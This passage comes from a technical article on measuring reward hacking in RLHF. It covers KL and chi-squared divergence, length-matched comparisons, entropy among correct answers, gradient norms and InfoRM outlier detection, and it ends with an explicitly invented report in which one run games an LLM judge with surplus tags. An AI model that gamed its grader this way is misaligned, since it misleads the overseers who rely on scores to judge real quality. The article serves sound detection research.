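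Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, found both effects in chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Without a KL penalty, win rates against the supervised model, as judged by GPT-4, fell sharply late in training. Adding the penalty prevented the fall but also limited the gains.

### The grader's score and an independent check

The gain in grader score is the simplest figure to report beside KL, and training software already logs it. A run with 12 nats of KL and no gain has drifted from the reference model. A large gain shows pressure on the grader, but it can come from either hacking or real improvement.

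An average gain can also hide losses on some prompts. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a model on MATH without regularisation, accuracy between steps 250 and 1,000 rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest group of questions but fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest. Reporting gains by difficulty requires no extra sampling if the developer knows the starting model's accuracy on each group.

To tell hacking from improvement, the developer needs a judgement that training didn't optimise, which can come from people, a stronger grader or an exact check. In their summarisation experiments, Ackermann and colleagues sampled 4,096 pairs of answers from the current policy, had the gold grader label them, and measured how well the training grader predicted those labels. Testing on current answers matters because a grader's accuracy on the data it was trained on can stay high long after the policy's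 answers have stopped resembling that data.

A stronger grader misses any error it shares with the weaker one. People miss errors too, and their time is expensive. With 400 comparisons, a measured win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. If a policy hacks in only 1% of its answers, a reviewer has to read about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one hack.

### Finding where the nats went

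The KL between the two models' score distributions is the part of the total KL that shows up in the scores. A developer can estimate it by scoring a batch of answers from each model, sorting the scores into bands and comparing the share of answers in each band. This doesn't require the probability of any answer, so it works even on a model available only through an interface that returns text.

The estimate has a ceiling, however, which depends on the number of bands. If each of ten bands holds a tenth of the reference model's answers, the estimate can't exceed ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Finer bands raise the ceiling, but 1,000 reference answers can't support an estimate much above ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. A policy whose typical answer outscores everything in the reference sample has moved too far for this method to measure. The estimate also doesn't capture lost variety among equally scored answers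 or show whether the higher scores are deserved.

A length-matched comparison like Singhal and colleagues' can show whether longer answers explain the gain, and it reuses answers the developer has already scored. It requires that answer lengths before and after training overlap, and it can't detect a hack unrelated to length.

Lost variety requires its own measurement. The entropy among correct answers is

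H(correct answers) = average of −ln P(y) over the policy's correct answers + ln a

where a is the policy's accuracy on that prompt. Both terms come from sampled answers, but each prompt needs many samples and a way to check correctness. The figure falls when a policy repeats itself, even if its accuracy doesn't change.

This entropy includes variety in both wording and method, and in a long answer most of it usually comes from wording. A policy could drop one of its two solution methods and lose at most 0.69 nats, out of perhaps 50, from the choice of method, then offset that loss by varying the wording of the other method more. Counting distinct methods, or measuring success over many attempts, catches the loss of a method. If the check can be hacked, the entropy also includes variety among hacks. Conditional KL is a related measure that compares the policy's correct answers with the reference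 model's.

### Chi-squared divergence

*Chi-squared divergence* replaces the logarithm of the ratio in KL with the ratio itself:

χ²(P‖Q) = average of P(y)/Q(y) over the policy's answers − 1

Chi-squared divergence is far more sensitive than KL to behaviour that was rare under the reference model. Of the two policies described earlier with a KL of 0.60 nats, the one that cites an invented test in 10% of its answers has a chi-squared divergence of 99.8, while the one that only dropped some honest answers has 0.82. A policy that had learned a rare but excellent tip would also reach 99.8, so a high value is a reason to read the answers but doesn't show whether they are good or bad.

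Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, connect this divergence to true quality. Let r be the correlation between grader score and true quality across the reference model's answers, and let g be the gain in average grader score. If both gains are in units of their standard deviations under the reference model, then

gain in true quality ≥ (1/r) · [ g − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

The part of the score unrelated to true quality can have contributed at most the square root to the gain. When the right-hand side is positive, true quality has risen. That rules out reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, since their definition requires true quality to fall below the reference policy's.

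The guarantee holds only for small score increases. If scores follow a normal distribution, r is 0.8, and training raises the mean score by one standard deviation, then KL is 0.5 nats, χ² is 1.72, and true quality must have risen by at least 0.27 standard deviations. Once the shift passes about 1.34 standard deviations, or 0.9 nats, the bound no longer guarantees any improvement.

The bound is too loose to be useful for larger runs. Chi-squared divergence is always at least e^KL − 1, because an average ratio can't be smaller than the exponential of the average log-ratio. At a KL of 10 nats, it is at least 22,025, so even with r at 0.99, the grader score would have to rise by 21 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed anything. Harmless drift in wording can account for all 10 nats. For long answers, it is more useful to compute chi-squared divergence for a chosen feature, such as whether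 an answer contains surplus tags.

Laidlaw and colleagues mainly propose measuring the divergence over the *states* a policy visits (the situations its actions lead to) together with the actions it takes there. In one simulated task, a policy gives insulin to diabetic patients, and the grader puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at every step hardly changes the distribution of actions, but the patients' glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range.

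In this task, the choice of distribution to penalise mattered far more than the choice between KL and chi-squared. The starting policy had a true reward of −72,600. Penalising divergence in the action distribution did not improve on that, giving −73,400 with KL and −74,800 with chi-squared. Penalising divergence over the states and actions visited gave −48,900 with KL and −47,600 with chi-squared.

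For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the states visited add no information beyond the distribution of answers, so the only remaining choice is which divergence to use. Laidlaw and colleagues compared chi-squared and KL penalties, using a small reward model as the grader and a larger one to stand in for true quality. The median true reward was 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty, 16.81 with the KL penalty, 16.37 for the starting model and 9.16 without regularisation. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the spread across random seeds with KL. Both results use the penalty weight that gave the best true reward, which a developer would normally not know.

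States matter more for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. Measuring divergence over states requires a *discriminator*, a second network trained to distinguish the policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. The developer must keep training it as the policy changes, and its errors carry over into the divergence estimate.

### Warning signs during training

The gradient norm takes almost no extra computation, since many training programs already compute it to limit the size of updates. In one of Ackermann and colleagues' runs with the GSM8K judge, it rose just as true accuracy began to collapse. A developer can therefore use a rise as a signal to stop and read some answers. But the norm also spikes for harmless reasons, such as a reference reset, and its size depends on the model and the batch, so the best comparison is with earlier values from the same run. A low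 norm can also be falsely reassuring if the policy has settled at a flat optimum where the grader is wrong.

The regularisation in the table's last column penalises this norm. Computing the penalty means estimating the slope twice, the second time after a tiny change to the parameters. In the MATH runs, this raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

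Miao and colleagues look for hacking in the grader's internal representation of each answer. Their reward model, InfoRM, passes its input through a bottleneck that keeps what predicts people's preferences and discards much of the rest. They measure how far each new answer lies from the supervised model's answers in this compressed space. They use *Mahalanobis distance*, which counts a deviation as larger in directions where the supervised model's answers vary little. An answer is an outlier if fewer than 1% of the supervised model's answers would be expected to lie that far out.

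Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that GPT-4 had labelled as hacked appeared as outliers. The share of outliers stayed low early in training and rose sharply later. GPT-4 looked for known patterns such as excessive caution, repetition and straying from the question, so the result is weak evidence that unfamiliar hacks would also appear as outliers.

The method needs a specially trained grader, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation were more scattered and didn't reliably indicate hacking. Like KL, the method treats the supervised model's answers as normal, so it will miss a hack that is already common in that model and might flag an unusually good answer.

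### A sample report for two runs at 12 nats

The following report is invented. A developer trains a model twice to solve word problems, using a language-model judge that passes or fails each answer. Both runs start from the same supervised model, which is also the reference. The developer holds out 500 problems with known answers. After reading some answers from Run B, the developer also counts how many contain surplus tags.

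| Measure | Reference model | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL from reference model (nats) | 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Judge's pass rate | 45% | 47% | 90% |
| Accuracy by exact check | 40% | 42% | 30% |
| KL of the judge's verdicts (nats) | 0 | 0.001 | 0.45 |
| Mean length (tokens) | 180 | 260 | 185 |
| Gain in pass rate at equal length (points) | – | 0 | 45 |
| Entropy among correct answers (nats) | 60 | 51 | 58 |
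| Gradient norm, end of run relative to middle | – | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| Answers with surplus tags | 0.1% | 0.1% | 60% |
| Chi-squared divergence for surplus tags | 0 | 0 | 359 |
| Outliers under a separate InfoRM grader | 1% | 4% | 52% |

Run A has drifted toward longer, less varied answers, but the judge's pass rate has barely risen. The two-point rise in accuracy is within the margin of error for 500 problems. The developer may still want to fix the loss of variety, which the pass rate doesn't reflect.

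Run B has hacked the judge. Its pass rate doubled while its accuracy fell by ten points, so at least 60% of its answers now pass despite being wrong. The length-matched gain rules out longer answers as the cause, and the count of surplus tags suggests what the judge is rewarding. The rise in tags accounts for about 3.5 of the 12 nats. Much of the remaining KL may be drift like Run A's, so the hack can account for only a minor part of the total KL even when it is severe.

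If Run B's accuracy had risen to 85%, its KL, pass rate and verdict KL could all have been the same. The gradient norm and the outliers might have looked suspicious either way. The exact check on 500 problems would have shown that the run had succeeded.
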